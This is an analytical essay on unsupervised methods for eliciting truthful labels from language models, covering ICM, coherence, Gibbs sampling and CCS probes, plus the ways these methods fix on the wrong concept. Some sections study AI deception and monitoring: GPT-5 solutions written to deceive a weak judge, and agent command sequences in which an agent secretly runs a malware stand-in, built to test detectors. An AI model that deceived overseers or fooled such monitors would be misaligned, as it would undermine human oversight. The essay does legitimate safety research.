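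A labelling that the model would hardly ever expect can get a perfect score for mutual predictability once all the labels are in place. For example, suppose someone labelled claims True whenever a parody newspaper might print them. If the model recognized the pattern, it could very easily predict each label from the others. ICM therefore has to rely on something other than this score to avoid such labellings. The wording of the claims points to the intended concept, and the search starts from a few random labels, so it would have to find the parody pattern by chance before it could strengthen it.

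Replacing mutual predictability with coherence would help less than the sauce example suggests, because coherence penalizes a rare concept only once. Suppose a model considers one concept 30% likely and another 1% likely before it sees any labels. The rare concept starts about 4.9 bits behind. If the model then predicts 100 labels at 0.95 each under the rare concept and 0.90 each under the common one, the rare concept wins, with a total log probability of about −14.0 bits against −16.9. The initial penalty decides the outcome when there are only two answers, but a small advantage in predictability outweighs it over hundreds of labels.

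Qiu and colleagues also expect the two measures to agree closely on large datasets, because once the model has seen enough examples, a few more hardly change its predictions. This makes it reasonable to apply their theory to ICM. It also means coherence has much the same weakness as mutual predictability on large datasets, which are the ones that matter.

### From short descriptions to accurate answers

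A label with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to record, so reversing the sign of coherence gives the number of bits needed to record the whole set of labels. Searching for coherent labels therefore means searching for labels that take few bits to record. Mayonnaise on both takes 1.74 bits, and jam on both takes 6.64. For 100 claims, coin-flip labels take about 100 bits, while labels that the model predicts with probability 0.90 each take about 15.

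A short description is evidence of accuracy only if some correct labels are available for comparison. At most $2^{20}$ labellings, about a million, can have descriptions of 20 bits or fewer. Suppose one of them agrees with the correct labels on 40 randomly chosen claims. A labelling that was only half right would do this with a probability of one in $2^{40}$, so the chance that any half-right labelling among the million does so is about one in a million. If the search could choose among all $2^{100}$ labellings of 100 claims, agreement on 40 claims would prove little, because many bad labellings would also agree on those 40.

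Qiu and colleagues turn this argument into a bound. Let $\alpha$ be a labelling's accuracy on all the questions and $\alpha_{\text{known}}$ its accuracy on $N$ randomly chosen questions whose answers are known. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, every labelling satisfies

$$|\alpha - \alpha_{\text{known}}| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{-2\chi + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

For a 20-bit labelling, 1,000 known answers and $\delta = 0.05$, the two accuracies differ by at most 15 percentage points. The bound is much looser for labellings of the size ICM produces. If the model gives each of 2,560 labels a probability of 0.90, the labelling takes about 389 bits, and the bound is 39 points even with 2,560 known answers.

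The length of a description depends on the model that assigns the probabilities, so the next question is which model to use. Consider a learner that chooses labels by their accuracy on the known answers, minus a penalty for long descriptions. (Statisticians call such a penalty regularization.) Qiu and colleagues derive a lower bound on this learner's accuracy. Apart from terms that don't depend on the model $P$, the bound is approximately

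$$-\sqrt{\frac{2}{N \log_2(1/\delta)}}\;\; \mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{D}\,\|\,P)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that the correct answers come from. $\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{D}\,\|\,P)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits needed to record answers from $\mathcal{D}$ with a code designed for $P$. If two sets of answers are equally likely to be the correct one, but the model assigns them probabilities of 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.74 bits. A smaller divergence gives a better guarantee, so the best model is the one whose distribution is closest to $\mathcal{D}$. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the natural choice, because it has learned from the largest sample of human text.

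The paper acknowledges that the theorem only identifies the model with the best lower bound on accuracy, and that a method with a worse bound may still be more accurate in practice. It also points out that anyone could subtract something from a valid bound and call a method optimal for the result, so the theorem matters only if the bound is close to the real accuracy. The paper includes no experiment comparing coherence with other forms of regularization.

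The bound is also uninformative at ICM's scale. The proof assumes that $\log_2(1/\delta)$ is much larger than the description's length in bits. For the 389-bit labelling, "much larger" might mean ten times as large, or 3,890. With 2,560 known answers, another term in the bound would then subtract 174 percentage points from the accuracy, leaving no guarantee. The theorem is better read as an argument for using a pretrained model than as an estimate of the labels' accuracy.

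### When there are no known answers

Both results depend on known answers, but ICM's score has no term for accuracy on them. With $N = 0$, the first bound is infinite.

Qiu and colleagues reply that pretraining has already supplied the known answers. They start from an identity that holds for any two sets of data:

$$\log P(\text{new} \mid \text{old}) + \log P(\text{old}) = \log P(\text{new}) + \log P(\text{old} \mid \text{new})$$

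Let "old" be the pretraining data and "new" the labels that the search chooses. The pretraining data is fixed, so $\log P(\text{old})$ is constant. Choosing labels that are likely given the pretraining data is therefore the same as choosing labels that have a short description on their own and also help predict the pretraining data. If that data is mostly accurate, measuring how well the labels help predict it is roughly like testing them against known answers.

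They conjecture that maximizing coherence alone is then equivalent to the method with known answers, provided the number of unlabelled examples is similar to the number of comparable examples from which the model has effectively learned. Their argument is heuristic and assumes, for instance, that a model's total prediction loss is roughly proportional to its number of errors. No other result in the paper depends on the conjecture, but it is the part of the theory that covers ICM.

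The argument also assumes an ideal chain rule. The order of the examples makes no difference to a perfect Bayesian reasoner, but it affects a language model's predictions, whether the examples are in the prompt or used for fine-tuning. The same labels can therefore have different coherence in different orders. Qiu and colleagues treat the chain rule as a first approximation that should work reasonably well when the examples are well mixed.

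A harder problem is that pretraining data contains many false statements. Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that coherence would favour any consistent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory. They answer that most such theories are not coherent overall, because they contradict too much of what the model has learned. Their argument requires only that the correct set of answers be more coherent than an average set drawn from the model, so the model can be wrong about some questions.

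That condition is too weak for a search that has no known answers. Suppose a model gives one wrong set of answers a probability of 0.5, the correct set 0.3, and 20 other sets 0.01 each. A set drawn from the model takes 2.35 bits on average, while the correct set takes 1.74, so the condition holds. But a search for the most coherent set would still return the first one, which is wrong and takes only 1 bit. A few known answers could rule out this mistake. Without them, the search works only if the correct set is the most coherent one or nearly identical to it.

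### Whether correct answers are easier to compress

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training favours correct answers when correct and incorrect ones are equally common. He trained small language models from scratch on math problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then compared the probability the models gave the correct solution with the combined probability they gave all the wrong solutions his error generator could produce. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution 50% of the total probability.

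When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters favored the correct solution 59.0% of the time, while smaller models showed no preference on the same data. When every wrong solution followed one consistent false rule, the larger model's rate fell to 48.8%, or 49.3% when the solutions were equally long, so the false rule was about as easy to learn as the correct one.

Another of Krestnikov's experiments fits poorly with the idea that false answers are at a disadvantage because they take longer to describe. He made a false rule more complicated by giving it a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. The correct solution's share was 55.6% for the simplest rule and between 51% and 53% for the others, so the added complexity did not increase the correct solution's advantage. He concludes that compression motivated the research but that his experiments did not measure it as a mechanism.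 The simplest rule is also an exception to his main finding, because the model favored the correct solution even though the false rule was consistent, and he has no explanation for this.

Krestnikov used small models and artificial data. In ordinary text, correct arithmetic is much more common than any particular false rule, which should make a large pretrained model more likely to favor it. Krestnikov deliberately removed this difference in frequency. His results suggest that coherence will filter out scattered mistakes better than systematic ones, and that how well it filters out systematic mistakes depends heavily on how often they appear in the pretraining data.

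### Gibbs sampling

As with ICM's score, there are too many combinations to compare them all. Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method that changes one answer at a time:

1. Pick a question at random.
2. Put all the other questions and their current answers in the prompt.
3. Draw a new answer to the chosen question according to the model's probabilities, and replace the old one.

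A parameter $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampler favours likely answers. The sampler raises each probability to the power $\beta$ and rescales them to sum to 1. At $\beta = 1$ it uses the model's own probabilities, and at very high values it nearly always picks the most likely answer. If the chain rule holds and every combination of answers has nonzero probability, then in the long run the sampler visits each combination with frequency proportional to $2^{\beta\chi}$.

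Suppose each of the four combinations with mayonnaise on only one food has a probability of 0.001, and the four combinations without mayonnaise are lowered to 0.174 each. The sampler starts with mustard on the burger and ketchup on the fries. When it redraws the burger answer at $\beta = 1$, it has only a 0.3% chance of drawing mayonnaise, because mayonnaise rarely goes with ketchup. If it does draw mayonnaise, the next draw for the fries will also be mayonnaise 99% of the time. In the long run, the sampler spends 30% of its time on mayonnaise for both.

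At $\beta = 10$, that share would be 98%. But the chance of switching from mustard to mayonnaise would fall to less than one in $10^{22}$, so a run that started with mustard and ketchup would stay there in practice. The theorem guarantees convergence, but not within any particular time. ICM's search starts at a high temperature to reduce the risk of getting stuck.

Gibbs sampling uses the same prompts as mutual predictability, with all the other answers included, but it targets coherence. In the jam example, it would spend only 1% of its time on jam for both at $\beta = 1$. It also needs much less compute than ICM's search, because each update takes only one prompt. It only requires drawing answers, so it can handle open-ended questions as well as true-or-false claims.

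With fine-tuning, each update would require a new training run, so Qiu and colleagues redraw many answers at once. They train a model on a random portion of the current answers and use it to replace the rest. This closely resembles the version of ICM for long examples, which relabels one fold at a time. They say that a then-unpublished version of the ICM paper was the first to implement this method, and that each round trains a fresh model rather than continuing to train the previous one. If so, the software used in the experiments with Claude probably avoided the flaw in the published pseudocode.

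### How bootstrapping and debate fit in

Bootstrapping that draws each answer once, with the earlier answers in the prompt, produces exactly the distribution that Gibbs sampling approaches at $\beta = 1$, but it isn't a good way to find the most coherent answers. In the sauce example, a single pass has only a 30% chance of producing mayonnaise on both. Taking the most likely answer at each step is worse, since it starts with mustard or something else and never reaches mayonnaise. Repeated rounds can correct early mistakes in larger datasets, but Qiu and colleagues prove only that a single pass stays close to the target when $\beta$ is near 1.

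In debate, copies of a model argue for and against a claim and revise their arguments in response to each other. Qiu and colleagues treat the two arguments as answers to two questions, why the claim is right and why it is wrong. If the copies take turns, and each samples its new argument from the model's probabilities given the other's latest one, the debate is Gibbs sampling with two questions. If both reply at once to the previous round, as the published pseudocode seems to require, the two arguments in each round belong to separate exchanges and may not fit together.

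The comparison also leaves out the judge. In the usual proposals for debate, a judge decides which debater is right, and the hope is that true claims are easier to defend. A pair of arguments is coherent when each side anticipates the other well. That may help a judge, but it doesn't alone determine which side should win.

### A weak judge and deceptive solutions

Qiu and colleagues tested whether coherence could help a weak model detect deception by a strong one. They had GPT-5 answer advanced applied math problems from the HARDMath benchmark, once honestly and once with instructions to write incorrect but convincing solutions. They grouped the solutions into collections of about five related problems. The judge was Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model that could not have followed most of the mathematics.

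They first added up the log probabilities that the judge assigned to each solution separately, and the deceptive solutions scored higher. When they subtracted this sum from the coherence of the whole collection, the honest solutions scored higher. This difference, a form of pointwise mutual information, measures how much seeing some of the solutions helps the judge predict the others.

Qiu and colleagues argue that deceptive solutions fit less well with solutions to related problems because they have to avoid true statements that would expose them. It is also possible that the honest solutions used the same correct methods, while each deceptive one went wrong in its own way. In that case, how well solutions fit together would be a weaker signal of honesty if a model made the same mistake in every solution. Krestnikov's results with a consistent false rule are a reason to doubt Qiu and colleagues'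 claim that being plausible across many related problems amounts to being truthful. Qiu and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the signal would detect deception that arose naturally or through adversarial training.

The result also supports ICM less than it may appear to, because the honest solutions scored higher only after the team subtracted the judge's rating of each solution. Coherence and mutual predictability both include that rating, so a search that maximized either one could still select the deceptive solutions if they were individually plausible enough.

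Another experiment compared pretrained models, models trained to reason, and ordinary chat models as the source of the probabilities. The team used each kind to measure the coherence of eight chat models' answers to open-ended research questions, then checked whether coherence correlated with the eight models' ratings on a public leaderboard based on people's preferences. As the measuring models grew larger, the correlation improved most for pretrained models, less for reasoning models, and least for ordinary chat models. This fits the argument for pretrained models, but each correlation rests on only eight models, and people's preferences are a rough measure of truthfulness.

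### Gibbs sampling on grade-school math

In the GSM8K runs where accuracy rose and then fell, Qiu and colleagues used a form of Gibbs sampling to resample the small Llama model's written solutions. In the best setting, they ran 40 rounds, each time keeping a random 25 of the 100 current answers as examples and resampling the other 75.

When the program drew every answer using the current examples, accuracy varied widely between runs, and some runs collapsed into a narrow set of poor answers. The researchers therefore changed the method so that each new answer had an equal chance of being drawn using the current examples or as the model would have answered at the start. This change kept the answers from drifting too far, but the proof of convergence doesn't cover it.

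The table gives the original results and those of a later rerun, in percent, averaged over 100 runs.

| | Start | Best round of the average run | Average of each run's own best round | After 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.9 | – | 45.9 | 35.6 |
| Rerun, same questions | 23.3 | 45.7 | 56.2 | 44.9 |
| Rerun, 200 new questions | 30.5 | 39.3 | 46.6 | 38.1 |

Accuracy clearly improved, including on questions that were not part of the search. However, Meta, using its own prompts, reports 44.4% on GSM8K for the same model. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the model evidently started well below what it could do, and the search may mostly have recovered accuracy that a good prompt would also have achieved.

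Much of the fall from 45.9% to 35.6% is probably noise, so it isn't strong evidence that the search went on too long. If accuracy fluctuated randomly by about 5 points around a constant average, the best of 40 independent rounds would be about 11 points above that average. The rerun supports this explanation. Each run's best round was on average 11.3 points above the final accuracy, but accuracy averaged across runs fell only 0.8 points from its best round, so early stopping would have gained less than a point. The rerun also finished 9 points higher than the original with supposedly the same setup, and Qiu and colleagues don't explain the difference.

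The setting that worked best on the original questions differed most from true Gibbs sampling, which would keep 99 of the 100 answers as examples. When each round kept 85 answers, accuracy in the original experiment rose only to 27.7%. But that setting may have needed more rounds, since it redrew each answer only about six times over the 40 rounds, compared with 30 times in the best setting. In the rerun, all the settings ended within about two points of one another on the new questions.

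### When answers become too coherent

An experiment on writing style provides better evidence of over-optimization. Qiu and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost a job. They ran Gibbs sampling for 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until an answer about photosynthesis described "the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The answers became more alike, and so presumably easier to predict from one another, but worse as explanations.

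The emotional style won even though it began with only a quarter of the questions, so the search doesn't simply spread the majority's style. Qiu and colleagues say they picked the setup with the clearest effect, and that two other setups gave similar but less consistent results.

They identify two general causes of over-optimization. First, coherence may differ slightly from what people want, such as readable text, and a strong search can exploit the difference. Second, the search may cover too many questions from a narrow area in which the model learned little during pretraining, so that the new answers outweigh what it knew. Besides stopping early, they suggest using fewer questions or lowering $\beta$, but tuning these also requires correct answers.

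Training a model on its own answers can also fail when there are too many questions. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) studies reinforcement learning that rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer. Ding and colleagues had previously found that this kind of training was stable with up to 128 problems but failed with 512 or more. Ding's explanation is that, with $N$ problems, the parameters that affect only one problem get $1/N$ of the training signal, while a parameter that affects them all, such as a general bias towards "True", gets the whole signal. Adding problems therefore slows learning on each one and gives the shared bias more time to grow. Above a critical number of problems, the model ends up giving the same answer to all of them.

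Ding confirmed this in simulations and then trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to compare the sums of two groups of digits. The network never collapsed when its design cancelled out any shared bias, and it collapsed again when Ding added a shared bias back. A reward for keeping the two answers balanced also prevented the model from always giving the same answer, but accuracy still fell to chance because the answers settled into another pattern unrelated to the sums.

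ICM's consistency rules, like that reward, discourage a single answer to everything but leave many other patterns open.

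## Where the search settles on the wrong labels

ICM searches for labels that fit together, but these labels may not follow the concept people had in mind. Wen and colleagues designed one task to produce this mismatch.

### Poems about the sun

The researchers tested ICM on the preference of an imagined person who loves poems about the sun. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems, and the researchers kept only the pairs in which exactly one poem contained the word "sun". They counted that poem as the better one. The task description asked only which poem was better, so the model had no information about the preference. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, ICM did no better than guessing.

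The search starts with a few random labels, then the model predicts whether poem A is better than poem B. Its predictions reflect what it has learned about good poetry, such as fresh imagery or a steady rhythm. These qualities are unrelated to the test's preference for poems that mention the sun, so the poem that mentions it is labeled better about half the time. The new labels then serve as examples for later ones and reinforce the ordinary idea of quality. The final labels may describe a coherent taste in poetry that differs from the one in the test.

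The sun labelling could still have the higher score. Once a prompt holds dozens of examples in which the winner always mentions the sun, the pattern is easy to spot. Suppose the model predicts each of 100 such labels with a probability of 0.99, but predicts labels based on general quality with only 0.80, because poems of similar quality are hard to rank. Mutual predictability is then −1.0 for the sun labelling and −22.3 for the quality labelling. But the search would be very unlikely to find the sun labelling. If it starts with eight randomly labelled pairs, all eight labels favour the sun poem in only one run out of 256, and all eight favour the other poem just as often.

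Wen and colleagues say that the sun preference is not "salient" to the model. Salience is how readily a model treats a concept as what the labels are about, so it depends on the task's wording and the examples as well as on what the model has learned. Llama certainly has the concept of the sun, and naming it in the task description would probably fix this task. The failure is also easy to notice, since anyone who loves the sun could read a dozen labels and see that the wrong poems were winning. The more dangerous case is when the model has the concept that people asked for but another concept is more salient, especially if people can't check the labels.

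### Many features pass a consistency test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind raised this problem for CCS in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). CCS looks for truth in a model's activations by requiring confident and opposite answers to a statement and its negation. They proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can meet this requirement perfectly.

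Take the feature "the question begins with 'What'". Let $h(q)$ be 1 for questions that do and 0 for the rest, and define a probe by

$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$$

This probe sorts questions by their first word. Its two probabilities always add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is zero too, and no probe can have a lower total loss.

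The second theorem takes any probe and any other way of classifying the questions. Wherever the two disagree, it replaces both of the probe's probabilities $p$ with $1-p$, so that the new probe matches the other classification. For example, a pair of 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8. The sums, 1.1 and 0.9, are equally far from 1, so the loss stays the same if the confidence term treats both ends of the scale alike. The loss therefore gives no reason to expect a probe to track truth rather than something else. The theorems prove only that such probes exist. Training may not find them, and a linear probe may not be able to compute them.

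To see what training does find, the team added the word "Banana" to the end of half their film-review prompts and "Shed" to the rest, then trained probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%. Two standard methods for finding patterns in unlabelled data detected the added word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes. The feature each CCS probe learned depended only on its random starting point.

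In a more realistic version, the prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the probes may only have checked whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the text. A subtler experiment avoids this problem. In it, Alice sorted texts by topic and always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes also gave the wrong answers for companies but were accurate on other topics. The other unsupervised methods mostly gave correct answers.

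Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reach a similar conclusion from probability theory. The probabilities of any proposition and its negation add up to 1, whether the proposition is "this claim is true" or "this claim is true and most people believe it". Adding the other laws of probability would exclude some features but not isolate truth. Levinstein and Herrmann also trained CCS probes on simple facts and their negations. The probes had low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate, and most had learned to detect whether a sentence contained a negation.

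### Whether mutual predictability singles out truth

Wen and colleagues agree that many prominent features can satisfy simple logical rules, and reply that mutual predictability addresses the problem. They are partly right, because it excludes the vast majority of labellings. The theorems about CCS apply to any feature, including one that assigns questions to two groups by coin flips, but ICM would score that labelling very poorly because the model could not predict one label from the others.

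ICM's score doesn't exclude features that are simple or familiar. If every label depended on whether the prompt ended in "Banana", a model could learn the pattern from the examples and predict the labels almost perfectly. ICM has some protection against this because each label comes from the model's answer to a question about truth or helpfulness, and the model is unlikely to base that answer on the prompt's last word. Concepts that resemble the one in the question are a greater risk.

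Concepts other than truth can also produce coherent labels, and "what most people believe" is an obvious candidate. It satisfies ICM's logical rules, since a majority can't accept each of two incompatible answers unless some people contradict themselves. It should also be easy to predict for a model that has learned from human writing. Mahbub and colleagues showed that ICM can produce useful labels for what the majority in a country thinks, although it did poorly for some groups. With those labels in the prompt, models were more likely to answer two mutually exclusive options consistently than with the real survey answers.

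Suppose a dataset has 100 claims, and popular opinion is right about 90 of them. Labelling by truth and labelling by popular opinion then give different labels to only ten claims. If the model gives each of those ten labels a probability of 0.70 when they follow popular opinion and 0.60 when they follow the truth, and the other labels are equally predictable either way, the popular-opinion labelling has a total log-probability 1.5 nats higher. At $\alpha = 50$, this adds 77 points to its score, about as much as 38 contradictory pairs would subtract. If the two probabilities were reversed, the true labelling would lead by the same margin. Nothing in the score favours truth on these ten claims, so the result depends on how the model interprets the question.

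ICM's performance on TruthfulQA is evidence that the model sometimes interprets the label "True" as people would want. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote *TruthfulQA*'s 817 questions to test whether models repeat human falsehoods. The best version of GPT-3 answered 58% truthfully, and its false answers often matched popular misconceptions. A search that had settled on popular belief would have labelled many of those misconceptions True, so it could hardly have reached the 90.9% reported for ICM. ICM's consistency rule leaked information about the correct labels, but bootstrapping without that rule also did well on this benchmark.

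However, people answered 94% of the questions truthfully in the same study. On TruthfulQA, the truth is nearly the same as what a careful, well-informed person would say, so the benchmark can't be used to distinguish them. The two differ only where informed people are wrong or don't know the answer, which is where ICM is supposed to be most useful. A commenter on the blog post by Wen and colleagues said the important case is a related one, where a model knows very well what people want to hear and this differs from what it believes.

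Collin Burns, who led the work on CCS and later coauthored the ICM paper, discussed the danger in a 2022 blog post about how CCS could help align superhuman models. Burns wrote that CCS ignored a pretrained model's outputs because they essentially predict what humans would say. ICM, by contrast, takes its labels from those outputs. Burns also guessed that models of the time might represent only what a human would call true, and that a separate representation of what the model itself considers true might appear only in superhuman models.

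Burns expected a model to represent only a few truth-like features consistently, perhaps two to eight, so that researchers could list them all and then work out which one was the model's own belief. Farquhar and colleagues expect many more, because to predict internet text, a model has to keep track of what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of these sets of beliefs can be about as consistent as the model's own. Stricter consistency rules would not help much, since a good simulation of a consistent person would satisfy them too.

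It is also unclear what counts as a model's own belief. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) proposes a practical definition for chat models: the answer the ordinary assistant gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie. The researchers check consistency by sampling five answers to each question. They can then have the model play a character who denies the facts, and test whether a probe still recovers the original answer. A pretrained model has no default assistant character, so the definition doesn't carry over directly to ICM.

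### Harder tests with a substitute for ICM

Canavan and colleagues tested these worries in 2026 on data designed to be more like real uses of unsupervised elicitation. They argued that the usual benchmarks are too easy in three ways: truth is the most salient feature, about half of the claims are true, and every question has a definite answer. They built datasets that lacked each of these properties and compared the following methods:

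| Method | How it judges a claim | Labels used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | The model sees only the claim | None |
| Random few-shot prompting | The prompt also has examples with random labels | None |
| Bootstrapped prompting | The examples carry the model's own earlier predictions | None |
| CCS probe | A probe looks for confident, opposite answers to the two versions of each claim | None |
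| PCA probe | A probe follows the direction in which the two versions differ most across the data | None |
| Easy-to-hard probe | A probe learns from simple comparisons, such as whether one number is larger than another | Easy task only |

They also used randomly chosen probes as a baseline, and prompts and probes with correct labels as ceilings. None of the methods let the model write out its reasoning. They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for the tests with distracting features and the math data with an uneven mix of right and wrong solutions, the 70-billion-parameter version for the questions without definite answers, and both for the computer commands.

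The unsupervised probes had some help from labels that real users would not have. The team used the test labels to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true", and took activations from the layer where CCS worked best on the ordinary math data.

The team did not run ICM itself and used bootstrapped prompting as a proxy. They tested bootstrapping only in prompts, whereas ICM is mainly used for fine-tuning, and bootstrapping lacks ICM's rules for repairing contradictions. The results therefore suggest where ICM is likely to fail, but they don't prove that it does.

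### Professors, punctuation and politics

For the first test, the team showed the model one correct and one incorrect solution to each of a set of GSM8K math problems and had it decide which was more correct. In one version, the user says "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is" and gives the answer from one solution, chosen at random. In another, one solution has extra exclamation points, question marks and periods. In a third, one solution is written in the past or future tense.

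The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with odd punctuation, and within 2 points with a changed tense. The team attributes the difference to the professor's opinion being more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

A professor's opinion is also different in kind, because in ordinary text it is real evidence about the answer. A model whose labels follow the professor's opinion may still be judging correctness and just giving too much weight to a source that is useless in this dataset, though the user gets equally wrong labels either way.

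ICM's consistency rule would not obviously help here. If the professor agrees with the first solution, the claim "the first is more correct" gets the label True and the reverse claim gets False, so labels that always follow the professor contain no contradictions. These labels may also be highly predictable, because comparing two final numbers is much easier than checking a solution.

The second test used LIAR, a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement has one label for accuracy and another for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's predictions followed political leaning, as they should. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except combinations of several PCA probes still followed political leaning more than accuracy.

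The labels followed a different concept, although the prompt clearly named the right one. If the model had only lacked knowledge, its labels should have looked random. Low accuracy alone would not be surprising, since many of these statements are probably hard to check for an 8-billion-parameter model that can't look anything up.

The third dataset, Civil Comments, contains comments from news sites. When prompted to identify sexually explicit comments, most methods produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. The exception was bootstrapped prompting, which counts in ICM's favour because it is the method closest to ICM. However, bootstrapped prompting made the same mistake as the others on political statements.

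### Training data with almost no attacks

Training data for detecting rare dangers is usually nearly all safe. To imitate this, Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands that an AI agent ran while doing a task for a system administrator. In the malicious sequences, the agent also secretly downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. The training set was 50%, 99% or 100% safe, and the test measured AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one.

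When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method trained on them scored above 0.75, so even the best ranked at least a quarter of such pairs wrongly. The mix of examples did not affect the easy-to-hard probe, which learned only from number comparisons. The probe scored 0.87 with the larger Llama but only 0.67 with the smaller one, on which CCS could reach 0.75 with a balanced set.

Performance was already low with balanced data. In their blog post, Canavan and colleagues blame salient features such as the length of the commands. The data also had a less obvious flaw, because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones. A method could therefore have separated some of the sequences by writing style, without detecting anything malicious.

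The accuracy of the training labels is a poor guide here. If 990 of 1,000 sequences are safe, labelling them all "safe" is 99% accurate and very easy to predict, but it misses every attack. If all 1,000 are safe, the same labelling is completely correct, but a model trained on it could still learn only to answer "safe". ICM's consistency rules are meant to prevent this kind of uniform labelling, but here no logical rule connects one sequence to another.

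Bootstrapping may have the opposite problem. In the version that Shrivastava and colleagues used, each prompt held equal numbers of True and False predictions. On data that was 99% safe, most of the "malicious" examples in the prompt would probably be harmless, and the model would learn what an attack looks like from them.

On the math data, when every solution in the training set was wrong, the CCS and PCA probes did at least as well as with a balanced set. The team had expected them to do worse, because both methods first remove the average difference between texts that end in "True" and texts that end in "False". If every solution is wrong, every text ending in "True" is a false statement and every text ending in "False" is a true one, so removing the difference between the two endings should also remove the difference between true and false statements.

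As expected, the probes got significantly worse when every solution was correct. The team doesn't explain why the effect differed for wrong solutions. Perhaps wrong solutions vary more, from subtle slips to obvious nonsense, so the activations still differ according to how wrong a solution seems. An uneven training set doesn't always ruin an unsupervised method, and it is hard to predict when it will.

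### Confident answers to questions of value

A good method should also identify questions with no definite answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political statements, such as the claim that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite the statements so that none could be objectively right or wrong. Ideally, correct solutions would get very high truth scores, incorrect solutions would get very low ones, and political statements would fall in between.

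To measure this, let $G$ be the truth scores for math and $P$ those for politics, with averages $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$. The relative confidence on math is

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

Suppose half of the math solutions score 3 and half score −3, for a variance of 9. If the political statements score 1 or −1 equally often, the result is 4.5/5, or 90%. If they also score 3 or −3 equally often, the result is 50%, because the method's confidence is the same for politics as for math.

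No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the math solutions. Some probes scored low because they had learned to tell math from politics, which pushed the two averages apart. The researchers admit that such an unnatural mixture made this more likely. Other methods scored low because they treated political opinions as ordinary facts. Bootstrapped prompting labelled all the liberal answers correct, according to the researchers' blog post.

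ICM could easily do the same. Its only labels are True and False, so it has none for claims that are neither. Its search can leave a claim unlabelled when the model is unsure, but "liberal answers are correct" is a simple pattern that makes political labels very predictable. The model would then be confident because it had found a pattern, whether or not the question had an answer.

### Two partial remedies

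Canavan and colleagues tried combining many probes, hoping that at least some would detect the right concept. They used either random probes or the main directions found by PCA, up to 256 at a time. In one version, a program adds the probes one by one and reverses any probe that disagrees with the current total on more than half of the examples. The result reflects what most of the probes have in common. This helps if their mistakes differ, but if most of them respond to the professor's opinion, the combined prediction will follow that opinion too.

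The other remedy was to add an easy task, number comparison, with correct labels. The team trained probes to minimize the CCS loss on the hard data and to answer the easy task correctly. They also combined probes, giving each a weight that grows exponentially with its AUROC on the easy task, so a probe that scores 0.90 counts about 55 times as much as one that scores 0.50.

Both remedies sometimes helped, but neither was reliable. Combinations of PCA probes avoided the mix-up between accuracy and political leaning on LIAR, but not the one between explicitness and toxicity on Civil Comments. On the mixture of math and politics, a combination weighted by the easy task was worse than some other methods at ranking math solutions. Rescaling the probes to give each equal influence further reduced accuracy on the problems with a professor. A method that other researchers designed to remove distracting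 features made no appreciable difference on those problems.

A more basic limit of easy labelled tasks is that they can't separate truth from human opinion, although they can rule out length or political leaning as the intended concept. It is true that 51 is larger than 37, but everyone also believes it, a textbook would say it and nobody would mind hearing it. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that this problem affects all training on correct labels, because people can label only statements whose truth they already know. A probe might therefore learn to detect statements that scientists accept or that are easy to verify online, and it would still pass every test that people could write. Adding well-known misconceptions to the easy task would rule out popular belief, but not expert belief.

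### Why these failures stay silent

In all of these experiments, the researchers found the failures by comparing the results with correct labels, which a real user of ICM would not have. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for AIs breaking the law in ways people would not notice. If the system tracks the wrong feature, the user may learn this only after it has missed something catastrophic.

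Labels that follow the professor can be consistent, score highly and be easy for the model to learn, so the usual signs of success would not reveal the mistake. Suppose a user sets aside a tenth of ICM's labels, trains the model on the rest and finds that it predicts 95% of the labels set aside. This would show that the labels follow some pattern the model can learn, but labels based on political leaning would pass this test just as well as correct ones.

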